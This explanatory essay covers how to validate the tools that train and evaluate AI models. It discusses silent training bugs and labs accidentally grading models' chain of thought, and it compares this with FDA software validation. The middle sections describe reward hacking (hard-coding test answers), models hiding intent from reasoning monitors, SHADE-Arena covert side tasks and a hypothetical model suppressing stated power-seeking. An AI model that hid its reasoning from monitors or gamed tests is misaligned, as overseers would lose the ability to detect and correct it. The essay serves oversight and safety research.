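# Validating the tools that train and evaluate AI models

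## What tools train and evaluate a model, and why can their bugs stay hidden?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. It acquires its abilities through training, an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until its output scores well on some measure. Besides the model itself, an AI lab needs tooling. Tooling is the software and procedures that produce, filter, label or score the data used to train or evaluate a model, such as programs that collect and filter text, score answers or run tests.

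Like all software, the tools that train and evaluate models have bugs. Many are only a nuisance because the program stops with an error message and an engineer fixes the fault. A silent bug gives wrong results without stopping the program or raising an alarm, and if the program is used in training, those results affect the model. Makers of drugs and medical devices have a similar problem because software runs much of their factories and laboratories. US rules have required device makers to validate such software since 1997.

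### The path of one document through a lab

Suppose someone posts a web page explaining how to add fractions. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, copies the page into a lab's collection. A data filter then decides whether the page enters the training data, and engineers set the proportion of each kind of text. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company built SmolLM3, a small open model. Mathematics made up 3 percent of the first stage of training, and computer code made up 10 percent. Trials with 25 percent code had lowered scores on English tests.

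The model learns by predicting each next token (a word or part of one) in the text that the filter and the mixture pass on. Training SmolLM3 this way took 384 processors nearly a month and used 11 trillion tokens, too many for anyone to read. If a filter rule meant to remove broken web code also matches the slashes in fractions, it removes pages that contain fractions, and the model gets worse at fractions without any error message appearing.

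At this point the model can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. The labelling pipeline (the instructions, people, models and software that attach judgements to data) supplies examples of what the lab wants. The fractions page might become an exercise, "What is 1/4 + 1/4?", with a worked answer by a paid writer. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to reproduce such answers, using a software mask that marks the answer as text to learn from and the question as text to skip. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on these later stages of training, devotes a chapter to a masking bug that silently ruins the fine-tuning.

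For many tasks, people find it easier to compare answers than to write them. Labellers therefore choose the best of several answers to a question, and the lab trains a reward model to predict their choices by scoring each answer. The reward model can then score the answers that people don't have time to read. In an early OpenAI experiment, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the model made 2 million attempts at a task for which there were at most 60,000 human comparisons.

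Reinforcement learning uses such scores to train a model. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt is called an episode, and the task, its surroundings and its grader together are called an RL environment. A grader is any code or model that scores attempts, in training or in evaluation, so a reward model is one kind of grader. A short program that compares the answer with "1/2" could grade the fractions exercise, but it might grade badly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, points out that a program that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5".

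The last tool is the evaluation harness, the software that gives the model test tasks, runs it, scores the results and reports them. Managers read the report and decide whether to release the model. Several tools separate the report from the web page, and each uses the previous tool's output without checking it. An error in any of them appears in the report, if at all, as a slightly different percentage.

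### Checking a tool against its specification and against its purpose

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the quality of medicines and medical devices. Its Current Good Manufacturing Practice regulations set minimum requirements for how drug companies design, monitor and control manufacturing, from raw materials to laboratory tests. The FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* explains why testing the finished drug is not enough. Testing destroys the tablets, so a company may test only 100 from a batch of 2 million, and every step of manufacture has to protect quality. Some of those steps rely on software to control equipment and store test results, and a software fault can spoil a batch or make a spoiled batch look sound. The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) states that device makers must validate any software that automates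 part of production or their quality system, including off-the-shelf software, as well as computer systems that keep electronic records. Of the 242 device recalls between 1992 and 1998 that the agency traced to software, 192 came from defects introduced by later changes to the software.

The same guidance distinguishes verification from validation, which programmers often treat as the same thing. Verification checks that a tool matches its specification. Validation shows with evidence that the tool does what people need in actual use. The intended use of a tool, or of one of its functions, is the specific job people rely on it to do.

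A grader can apply its rubric correctly and still fail to measure what the lab needs. Suppose a lab wants to recognise good news summaries, and its rubric awards full marks when every statement in the summary appears in the article. A programmer writes a grader that applies this rubric without error, so it passes verification. But a summary that consists of the article's first three sentences gets full marks, and a model that trains against this grader will learn to copy. Checking the code against the rubric, however carefully, would not reveal the problem, because the fault is in the rubric.

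Something close to this happened in the OpenAI experiment. Ziegler and colleagues told their labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not tell them to penalise copying. The resulting model copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time when it summarised Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time with news articles. The labellers preferred the model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries for 96 percent of the posts and 84 percent of the articles. But in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a shorter account of the same work, the researchers judged that the reference summaries captured the overall message better. They suspected that labellers in a hurry had checked for copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

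### Why a faulty tool raises no alarm

*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) describes how ordinary tools can catch a crash from its error message, an endless loop from a time limit, and a memory fault from a standard checking program. Silent bugs have no such universal sign. What counts as a correct result depends on the function, its input and its context, so somebody has to design a check for each case.

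Most silent bugs, meaning those that raise no error message, seem to lie outside the model itself, though the evidence comes from small samples. *torchtest2* (2026), which presents a tool for checking models written in the programming framework PyTorch, reviewed 28 reported bugs with reproduced code. Thirteen raised an error message, six were actually questions, and nine were silent. Six of the nine silent bugs could not be caught by a tool that examines only the model. In one of these, the code shuffled inputs and labels independently, so inputs no longer matched their labels, but training still ran. In a second collection, such a tool could not have caught 15 of 18 silent errors. Software from experienced teams also has silent bugs. The *TTrace* (2025) checker found three new ones while its developers were testing it on old bugs from NVIDIA's widely used training software, and NVIDIA confirmed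 all three.

Training makes bugs harder to notice because it improves whatever score it receives, right or wrong, so the engineer sees the curve rise in either case. Verma mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Missing data can also go unnoticed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), an experiment on the language in which models reason, used a reward that depended partly on whether the model had obeyed an explicit instruction about language. During a pilot, the instruction never reached the reward code, which returned zero. Because zero is a valid score, no error message appeared, and the run became a different experiment. The researchers' training program now will not start if the data contain no such instructions.

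The model also adapts to the fault. If a grader's errors are random, the model may still learn. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the questions. The model still rose from about 5 percent to 72 percent on a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 76 percent with correct rewards. An engineer who saw the 72 percent would have little reason to suspect that the grader was wrong on 40 percent of the questions. Another model collapsed when researchers reversed 30 percent, so this tolerance is unreliable. Errors that follow a pattern do more damage if the model can produce that pattern. In a different experiment, the grader wrongly accepted answers containing the trigger word "python". A model trained this way scores well by the faulty grader's count, but only 0.6 percent of its answers were correct at the end, compared with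 85.6 percent with a sound grader.

A separate evaluation may miss this fault because it may share it. A lab that uses one answer-comparing program for both training and testing will reject "0.5" in both. When test questions leak into the training data, scores rise, and Bajaj (2026) observes in *Evaluation Blindness* that none of the usual training measurements can distinguish that rise from real improvement. Evaluation by human judges can have the same problem. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labellers whose choices had trained it, since a good result shows that the model fits those people's judgements but not whether the judgements were any good.

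Often there is also no correct answer to compare with, since nobody knows in advance what score a new model should get. When Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, the logs showed nothing odd for two days. The loss, a measure of prediction error, was falling, and benchmark scores were improving. At about 1 trillion tokens, the engineers compared the model with saved versions of its predecessor. The new model had 3 billion parameters and the old one 1.7 billion, yet the new one was doing worse than the old one had at the same point in training. The cause was a random seed, the number that starts a random-number generator. The engineers had split the new model across pairs of processors, and the code gave each half the same seed, so the starting weights of the two halves were correlated when they should have been independent. The team fixed the seed and restarted the run. It could make the comparison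 only because it had trained a similar model before and kept the intermediate versions.

Where no older model exists for comparison, a written specification can serve instead. Bajaj describes a bug in TRL, Hugging Face's reinforcement learning library. Under one setting, the code used an average over the whole answer for a correction that it should have computed separately for each token. According to Bajaj, the loss fell normally and the rewards looked healthy. A contributor found the error by comparing the code with the published specification of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Nobody knows how many training runs the bug affected, or how badly.

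### The sign flip of 2019

The best-known silent bug in this field comes from the same OpenAI project as the copied summaries. In another of the project's tasks, a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model had to continue a passage from a book in a positive and happy tone. The researchers trained a reward model on labellers' choices, as described above.

Reward alone would have given poor text. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model on it without any restraint, the output degenerated into strings of cheerful words such as "easily easily easily". They therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

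R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here x is the passage, y is the continuation and r is the reward model's score. π(y|x) and ρ(y|x) are the probabilities that the model in training and the original GPT-2 give to the continuation, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is large when the model in training gives a continuation a much higher probability than the original does. Its average is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

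Then somebody refactored the code, reorganising it without intending to change what it did, and flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. OpenAI has never published the exact change. A 2024 forum post by a user named Writer offers a plausible reconstruction, in which the code with the wrong sign computed both the penalty and the total, so the penalty changed sign twice and came out as before, while the reward changed sign once.

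| State of the code | What training maximised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As intended | r − β log(π/ρ) | Fluent, cheerful text |
| Sign of the total flipped | −r + β log(π/ρ) | Gibberish, since departing from normal text now earns reward |
| Signs of total and penalty flipped | −r − β log(π/ρ) | Fluent text of the kind labellers liked least |

The text stayed readable because the training objective still favored continuations that were likely under the original model. For the intended objective, the best possible model gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) · e^(r/β), where ρ(y|x) is the original model's probability and the second factor grows with the reward r. Reversing the reward changes this expression to ρ(y|x) · e^(−r/β). Nonsense therefore remains rare, but among fluent continuations, the ones with the lowest reward now gain the most.

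Training would have begun with ordinary GPT-2 continuations, some a little gloomier or cruder than others. The reward model gave the gloomier and cruder ones low scores, the flipped sign turned these into high scores, and the algorithm made similar text more likely in the next batch. This continued until the model was producing the kind of text that the reward model scored lowest. Labellers had been told to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, so the model quickly came to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage. If labellers were still rating new samples during the run, as Writer supposes, their low ratings made the reward model better at recognising the text that the bug was rewarding.

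No tool detected the bug, and the researchers, who were asleep while the model trained, noticed it only after training had finished. OpenAI suggested adapting the Andon cord from Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. With an equivalent, any labeller could have halted the training run. The remedy suits this bug because its effect was obvious from one look at the output.

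A subtler bug would have been harder to notice. If the refactor had reversed the reward only for, say, passages about illness, the average score might hardly have changed, and a labeller who could stop the training run would have had no strong reason to do so. In the same project, drops in label quality often went undetected until after a training run was complete. Labs have since had subtler reward bugs, including graders that accidentally scored a model's private reasoning.

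OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a bug that took months to trace. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 percent. No evaluation score had dropped and no training metric had jumped, and the increase did not seem alarming at the time. Use of the word grew further with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. That setting accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". In 76.2 percent of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward signal meant to encourage the personality scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

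OpenAI reports no coding error here. The signal was meant to reward playful language and it did, so this was a failure of validation, and comparing the code with its specification would probably have turned up nothing. OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy setting, but the model began mentioning the creatures in answers without that setting too, and text containing them entered the supervised fine-tuning examples for a later model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to use a written instruction to suppress the goblins in its coding tool.

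## What happened when AI labs accidentally graded their models' reasoning?

Most recent language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. A lab can read the CoT to find out how a model reached an answer and whether it cheated. Labs try to keep the CoT away from the graders that set rewards in reinforcement learning, because a model whose reasoning affects its score may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI disclosed that their training software had accidentally passed the reasoning of several released models to graders.

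### Why labs keep reasoning away from graders

OpenAI measured how much a model's reasoning helps to catch cheating while it was training what was then its most advanced model. *CoT Monitoring* (2025) describes how OpenAI gave an older model, GPT-4o, a simple instruction to look for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) in the new model's work on programming tasks. GPT-4o was much better at spotting the cheating when it could read the new model's reasoning than when it could read only the actions and outputs.

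Grading the reasoning can destroy this advantage. Suppose a model has to write a program that passes ten tests, and the problem is too hard for it. It could cheat by writing a program that recognises the ten test inputs and prints stored answers. A grader that only runs the tests gives this program full marks, whatever the model wrote in its reasoning. Now suppose the grader is a language model that also reads the reasoning and gives zero to any attempt that mentions storing the answers. Honest attempts get zero because they fail the tests, and so do attempts that cheat and mention it. Only attempts that cheat without mentioning it earn a reward, so training makes these more likely, even if the model has no intention of hiding anything.

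The lab then has a model that still cheats, and its monitor no longer detects the cheating. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of the model Claude Mythos Preview, the company tries to avoid this by keeping its monitoring and its audits of model behaviour out of training, as a lab would keep test questions out. It may investigate a problem that a monitor finds, but it does not use the monitor's output to reward the model.

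Reasoning text is an imperfect record of how a model reasons, even when no one has graded it. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model fully and accurately reports how it reasons, and it cites studies in which models left out important, unflattering information. It makes the weaker claim that a complicated plan by Mythos Preview should leave some trace in the reasoning text, unless training has taught the model to avoid leaving one. A model can do only a limited amount of work between one token and the next, so reasoning that takes many steps has to pass through the text. When Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model did just as well, which suggests that it was not hiding a code in its wording.

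### The exposures at Anthropic

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, counts three incidents at Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. In the earliest, the software that judged Claude Opus 4 received the model's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether it wanted to prevent this. No test of the code would have caught this, because a test needs a stated requirement to check against.

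By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wanted to avoid grading its models' reasoning, but a technical error exposed the reasoning anyway. The error affected fewer than 0.01 percent of training samples, most of them near the end of training. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process once it noticed the problem.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a separate and much larger error when it published its assessment of Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to a small group of customers. Reward code had received the model's reasoning in about 8 percent of RL episodes. These episodes all came from three parts of the training mixture: tasks in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering environments. Anthropic checks its environments for faults before training but did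 not catch this error, which had already affected the training of Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Such an error can be very small. The record of an episode normally contains the task, the model's reasoning, its actions and its final answer, and code has to remove the reasoning before the grader receives the rest. If the environment sends the whole record instead, the grader still returns a valid score.

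Anthropic did not think that this and the other errors it had found in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security posed a significant safety risk for a model with Mythos Preview's abilities. But it wrote that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

The company's next risk report, in August 2026, showed that the problem had not ended with Mythos Preview. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes its estimates of the share of training episodes with exposed reasoning. The share was 0.2 percent for Opus 4.6, 5.1 percent for Mythos Preview, 1.4 percent for Opus 4.7, 0.27 percent for Opus 4.8, and 2.7 percent for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The new figure for Mythos Preview is lower than April's 8 percent, perhaps because it leaves out episodes that Anthropic ran but did not train on. Zvi describes all the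 estimates as lower bounds. Anthropic admitted that it had found more sources of exposure after believing it had removed almost all of them.

### Did the exposure change the models?

Exposed reasoning affects training only if the score depends on it. One objection to the alarm over Mythos Preview is that the score did not depend on it. In office work or computer use, the score would depend on whether the model finished the task. A program that checks whether a spreadsheet cell contains the right total gives the same score whatever the model's reasoning, so the model gains nothing by changing that reasoning.

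This argument is sound for a grader of that kind, but the reasoning could easily affect the scores of other graders. A lab may include general rules of conduct in the instructions to a reward model, which would then mark down a stated intention to deceive. Even a reward model that is supposed to judge only whether the task is complete might lower its score if the reasoning showed a plan to fake the result. Anthropic states that in some cases the reasoning did reach preference models, its name for reward models. It is unclear how many episodes involved preference models, so the objection may hold for most of the 8 percent or for only a small part.

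Anthropic's tests of secrecy do not rule out some effect. In SHADE-Arena, a model must carry out a side task alongside its main task without a monitor noticing. Earlier Claude models almost never managed this when they wrote long chains of thought. Mythos Preview managed it about 3.8 percent of the time, which Anthropic called a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control what its reasoning contains. Other tests showed no such change. On Minimal-LinuxBench, a similar test that Anthropic has not made public, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than its predecessor depending on the setting. It was also worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret through a long conversation.

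In April, Anthropic did not know whether the exposure had significantly affected the model's reasoning. By August, according to Zvi, it believed the exposure had made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring, and it cited SHADE-Arena as the evidence. It saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful to how the model reached its answers.

There are other possible explanations for the SHADE-Arena result. The gap in ability between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gap between earlier releases, and a more capable model may be better at keeping secrets. Mythos Preview also began its training by imitating reasoning from older Claude models, which had imitated still older ones. Some of the oldest had been under some pressure to keep harmful content out of their reasoning, and Mythos Preview may have inherited this tendency.

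Rewards can also affect a model's reasoning when the grader receives only the final output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* reports from experiments that penalising a property of a model's output can suppress the same property in its reasoning. The researchers' two remedies made the reasoning easier to monitor in two of their three settings without reducing task performance. In Redwood Research's post, one author guesses that Claude models reveal much less in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, and that the accidental exposures are not the main cause. He thinks a more likely cause is that Claude does not distinguish strongly between reasoning and output, so training on the output changes both.

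To find out what effect the exposure had, a lab would have to train the same model again without it and compare the two versions. Retraining a large model is expensive, but OpenAI did it for one of its own.

### The evidence from OpenAI

OpenAI found its cases by scanning its past training runs with a system it built to automatically detect when reasoning had been graded. In some recent runs, language models used as graders had received the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of the episodes.

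The discovery also undercut Redwood Research's earlier praise of OpenAI. In its post about Anthropic, Redwood had commended OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure, and had noted how willingly those models wrote about their intent to misbehave. Such openness seems to be weak evidence that no grader has read a model's reasoning.

OpenAI showed Redwood Research an early draft of its findings, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI that the exposure probably did little harm. OpenAI had compared the scores of graders that saw the reasoning with the scores of graders that did not. These scores agreed about as often as those of two graders that did not see the reasoning and had slightly differently worded instructions. Access to the reasoning therefore had no easily measurable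 effect on the scores.

OpenAI had also tracked a monitorability score, which measures how useful a model's reasoning is to a monitor, and it stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. In a smaller check related to the exposure, OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research judged that this evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the models.

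These measurements could still miss small or very specific effects. For example, two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree on 3 percent of episodes for no important reason. If access to the reasoning changed the score on another 1 percent, comparing the graders would not reveal it. Yet a training run contains so many episodes that even a tiny, consistent pressure could affect what the model learns.

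Redwood Research gives an example. Suppose that in 0.1 percent of the affected episodes the model mentions in its reasoning that it wants to gain power, and that the grader lowers its score in those episodes and no others. Over the course of training, the model learns to stop mentioning this goal. Its reasoning on every other subject stays the same, so the monitorability score does not move. The share of all episodes in which the grader applied this pressure would be

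1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%, or 1.5 in 100,000.

(The review gives 1.5 in 10,000, which would be correct if the model mentioned the goal in 1 percent of the affected episodes.) Redwood Research guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If so, the model would have produced about 150 million tokens in episodes where mentioning the goal lowered its reward.

Whether that is enough to change a model depends on how quickly weak pressure adds up, which Redwood Research estimates with a rough rule. Suppose the standard deviation in reward due to the reasoning is a ten-thousandth of the reward's overall standard deviation. Training on a million episodes should then change the reasoning about as much as training on a hundred episodes in which the reasoning alone decided the reward. The rule follows from the simplest form of reinforcement learning with small adjustments to the weights.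 Redwood Research knows of no strong evidence against it, but nobody outside the labs has tested it at this scale.

The review also argues that even 1.5 in 10,000 of OpenAI's reinforcement learning could plausibly exceed the amount in almost all published research on how fast such training damages monitoring. The correct amount is ten times smaller, so the argument is weaker for the 0.1 percent example. It still has some force, because OpenAI keeps the size of its training runs secret, so readers cannot make the comparison themselves.

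OpenAI tried to measure how quickly pressure changes a model's reasoning by applying it deliberately in experiments. Various amounts of training did not change various properties of the text, such as how confident it sounded. All but one of the experiments exposed more samples to this pressure than the accident had in any released model. Redwood Research found this compelling for the properties that OpenAI had studied. But a model might learn to drop a rare remark about its goals much faster, or much more slowly, than it learns to sound confident, and Redwood Research wanted further experiments on such remarks.

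OpenAI may already know that the example is wrong. Its staff told Redwood Research that they thought it unlikely but could not share their reasons. People or models reading the episodes might well have noticed a stated desire for power if it appeared in one in a thousand episodes. Redwood Research put the chance that the exposure had taught the models to suppress such remarks at perhaps 3 percent. If it did, a monitor would probably still catch a harmful action, since the model would have to reason about how to carry it out. The greater harm would be losing evidence about the model's goals, and later models that learn from its outputs might have the same problem.

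### How many episodes would someone have to read?

Redwood Research suggests a simple check that would probably have caught the largest exposure at Anthropic. Someone takes 100 random episodes and reads exactly what the reward code or reward model received in each. If a fraction p of all episodes contains the fault, the chance that a random sample of n episodes includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n

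At 8 percent exposure, the chance that all 100 episodes are sound is 0.92 to the 100th power, or about 0.0002, so the check finds the fault more than 99.9 percent of the time. At 0.01 percent, the upper limit for the earlier error in Opus 4.6, a check of 100 episodes would find it only about 1 percent of the time. The lab would need to read about 30,000 episodes to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

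| Share of episodes exposed | Where this rate applies | Chance that 100 episodes include one | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Mythos Preview, April estimate | 99.98% | 36 |
| 5.1% | Mythos Preview, August estimate | 99.5% | 58 |
| 2.7% | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 94% | 110 |
| 1.5% | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 78% | 199 |
| 0.2% | Opus 4.6, August estimate | 18% | about 1,500 |
| 0.01% | Earlier error in Opus 4.6, upper limit | 1% | about 30,000 |

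For small rates, the last column is close to 3 divided by p, which is a quick estimate for planning a check. At the lower rates in the table, a program has to do the reading, but it needs the same access to the grader's input.

These figures assume that the lab samples episodes at random from the whole run and that the person reading them recognises the fault on sight. Random sampling is difficult before a lab has trained a full-scale model on its environments, because it may not yet have a representative set of episodes. Redwood Research points out that a check after training could at least have protected the next model, which was Mythos Preview. The person reading the episodes also has to know that the grader's input should not include the model's reasoning. Someone looking for wrong scores may mistake an input that includes it for a normal, complete record.

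A lab can improve its odds of finding such a fault by choosing which episodes to check. Exposure at Anthropic was concentrated in three kinds of task, so drawing a few episodes from every environment would find a fault like this sooner than drawing from the whole mixture, which contains few episodes from the smaller environments. Redwood Research also suggests extra checks on the most influential parts of training, such as the end. If all the exposed samples in Opus 4.6 had fallen within the last hundredth of the run, the rate there would have been as high as 1 percent, and checking about 300 episodes from that part would have been enough to find the fault.

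### Changing only the reasoning

A more thorough check looks for any effect of the reasoning on the score, and software can run it on far more episodes than a person could read. Redwood Research describes the procedure:

1. Take a random sample of finished episodes, each with its score.
2. In each one, replace the reasoning with different text and leave the task, the actions and the final answer exactly as they were.
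3. Send both versions through the grader again.
4. Compare any change in the score with the variation that appears when the grader scores an unchanged episode twice.

Step 4 is easy when the grader is an ordinary program with no randomness, because any change in a score means the reasoning influenced it. A reward model or a language model may give the same episode slightly different scores, in which case the lab has to compare averages. Suppose scores run from one to ten, and two scorings of the same episode typically differ by about 0.7 points (one standard deviation). If the new reasoning shifts the average by half a point, the lab needs about 16 pairs of scores for an 80 percent chance of detecting the shift by the usual statistical standard. Redwood Research also imagines a grader that mostly ignores the reasoning but changes its score by one point in 1 percent of cases. If those changes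 all go in the same direction, the average shifts by only 0.01 points, and the lab would need nearly 40,000 pairs.

The choice of replacement text matters as much as the number of pairs. If one bland passage replaces another, even a grader that punishes every confession will give both the same score. The lab should also insert the statements it most wants to keep visible, such as a plan to fake a test result or a wish to avoid oversight. In the example about power, the model mentions its goal in one affected episode out of a thousand, so a comparison on ordinary episodes would include very few such statements. If the tester adds one to every episode in the sample, a few dozen pairs will be enough to show a clear drop in score from a grader that reacts to it.

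It would also help if labs reported the size of the effect in a form others can use. Redwood Research asked for the average difference between the rewards graders give with and without seeing the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the reward over training. This would measure how much the reward depended on the reasoning, and anyone who also knew the number of episodes could apply the rough rule about weak pressure.

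The rescoring procedure can miss an exposure that has not yet had any effect. A grading program may receive the reasoning but ignore it, so the scores stay the same until someone edits the program or replaces it with a language model. To catch this, a lab can put a unique string in the reasoning and search for it in the grader's input. Rescoring is still needed to find out whether the reasoning affects the scores.

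### What prevention might have cost

Redwood Research estimated how much work it would have taken to avoid the exposure in Mythos Preview, and called the estimate wild speculation by outsiders. It assumed that many groups at Anthropic were building RL environments in parallel, that any of them could make the mistake, and that nobody was responsible for preventing it. Under those assumptions, noticing the fault in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken one person a few hours. Setting up a process that caught faulty environments fairly reliably before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

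The August figures suggest that the second estimate was optimistic, since Anthropic kept finding new sources of exposure after it thought it had removed nearly all of them. Even if the work took ten times as long, it would take one person about five months, which is little for a company that trains models on this scale. Redwood Research acknowledges that Anthropic may have had other priorities, because its safety case for Mythos Preview did not rely heavily on the reasoning being easy to monitor.

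Anthropic has since changed the default. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, describes measures that hide reasoning from graders unless someone chooses to include it, along with tripwires in the graders that raise an alarm if it gets through. Previously, an environment's author could expose the reasoning by forgetting to hide it. According to a news item on the brokerage site Webull, the company aims to bring exposure below 0.1 percent of episodes. To confirm this with 95 percent confidence, a lab would need to read about 3,000 random episodes and find no exposed reasoning in any of them.

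## How do drug and device makers decide what software to validate, and how thoroughly?

An AI lab cannot check all its software as closely as Redwood Research proposes to check graders. Drug and device makers have faced the same limit for decades. Traditionally, they have put each system through a fixed sequence of documents and tests, a method called computerized system validation. In February 2026 the FDA issued guidance that encourages device makers to put most of their effort into functions whose failure could harm a patient.

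### One instrument's software, from requirements to release

Suppose a tablet factory's laboratory buys a liquid chromatograph, an instrument that separates a dissolved sample into its ingredients and draws a peak for each. The area under the drug's peak is proportional to its concentration. The instrument's software compares that area with the peak from a standard, a reference solution of known strength:

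drug per tablet = (sample area / standard area) × standard concentration × standard purity × volume

For example, the standard might contain 0.5 milligrams of 99 percent pure powder per millilitre and give an area of 2,000. If a tablet dissolved in 200 millilitres gives an area of 1,960, the software should report 97.0 milligrams. If a bug leaves out the purity, it will report 98.0. Both numbers look normal for a 100-milligram tablet. But if the lowest acceptable content is 95 milligrams, the bug will make a tablet that contains 94.5 appear to contain 95.5 and pass.

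Validation begins with written requirements. In its 2002 guidance, the FDA asked for documented requirements that fully define the intended use of any production or quality software, so that the company has something to compare its test results with. A specification then describes how the software will meet each requirement. A traceability matrix links the two to the tests, as in this invented extract for the chromatograph:

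| Requirement | Specification | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for the purity of the standard | Purity field and the formula above | Process a stored data set with a known answer of 97.0 mg | Pass |
| Let only authorised analysts change a calculation | Separate roles for trainees and analysts | Log in as a trainee and try to edit the formula | Pass |
| Keep the original result after reprocessing | Save each new result beside the old one | Reprocess a run, then reopen the original | Not yet run |

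Each row shows whether a requirement still lacks a test. Tracing tests back to requirements also shows which tests have no purpose.

The testing has three stages. In installation qualification, staff confirm that the right version is on the right computer, with the specified settings and data folders and a working connection to the instrument, but they don't test any calculations yet. In operational qualification, they check the functions against the specification, including how they handle faults. The tester processes the stored data set, logs in as a trainee, and perhaps unplugs the instrument halfway through a run to see whether the software marks the run as incomplete.

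In performance qualification, the laboratory's own analysts follow the written procedure with real tablets under ordinary working conditions. They might inject the same standard six times, require the results to agree within 2 percent, and compare the tablet results with those from an older method the laboratory trusts. This stage comes closest to validation in the FDA's sense, while the earlier stages are mostly verification.

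The laboratory can use the software for real batches once the quality unit (the group with authority to approve or reject procedures and products) has approved the final report. Later versions go through change control, in which someone assesses each change and decides which tests to repeat.

The purity bug could go undetected through all of this. If the tester enters a purity of 100 percent because it is a convenient number, the correct and faulty formulas give the same answer, and the matrix records a pass. During performance qualification, normal variation between tablets could hide an error of 1 percent. Whether the laboratory finds the bug depends on the purity value used in one test, and a reviewer who checks only that every row has a test and a signature will not notice it.

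### GAMP 5 and its software categories

Many companies organise validation using GAMP 5 (Good Automated Manufacturing Practice), a guide from the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, an industry association. The guide is not legally binding, but the FDA lists it as a resource on validation methods. It groups software by how far the user has adapted it, because thousands of customers may already have found the faults in a standard product, while a laboratory's own script has had no other users.

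| Category | Kind of software | Example in the tablet laboratory | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure | Operating system, database | Record the version and confirm the installation |
| 3 | Standard product, used as supplied | Software in a weighing balance | Test it against the user's requirements |
| 4 | Standard product, configured by the user | Chromatography software with the laboratory's own methods and roles | Test the configuration as well |
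| 5 | Custom software | A script the laboratory wrote to calculate results | Also review the design and code, and test the parts separately |

Earlier editions of GAMP had a category 2 for firmware, the software built into equipment. GAMP 5 dropped that category without renumbering the others. One system can include software from several categories. If the laboratory adds its own calculation script to the chromatography software, the script belongs in category 5 and the rest stays in category 4.

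The categories roughly indicate how likely faults are and how much evidence the supplier can provide, but not how much harm a fault would do. A custom script that numbers the pages of a report is in category 5, while a standard balance that determines how much of the drug goes into a batch is in category 3. Companies that use GAMP 5 are therefore also supposed to assess the risk of each function.

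### How validation turned into paperwork

Francisco Vicenty, who managed the FDA's programme to improve device quality, explained the rule at the time in a webinar on the agency's draft guidance, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software* (2022). Device makers had to validate software according to an established protocol, validate every change before issuing it, and document each validation activity.

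An inspector who arrives a year after the tests can only read the records. Missing signatures are easy to spot, but recognizing a badly chosen test value takes time and knowledge of the software. Companies that feared inspections therefore had good reason to produce complete records, whatever the quality of the tests. They wrote step-by-step scripts for trivial functions and attached a screenshot to each step. If the written step was to press "Save" and the button was labelled "Store", the tester might have to write a deviation report, even though the software had worked.

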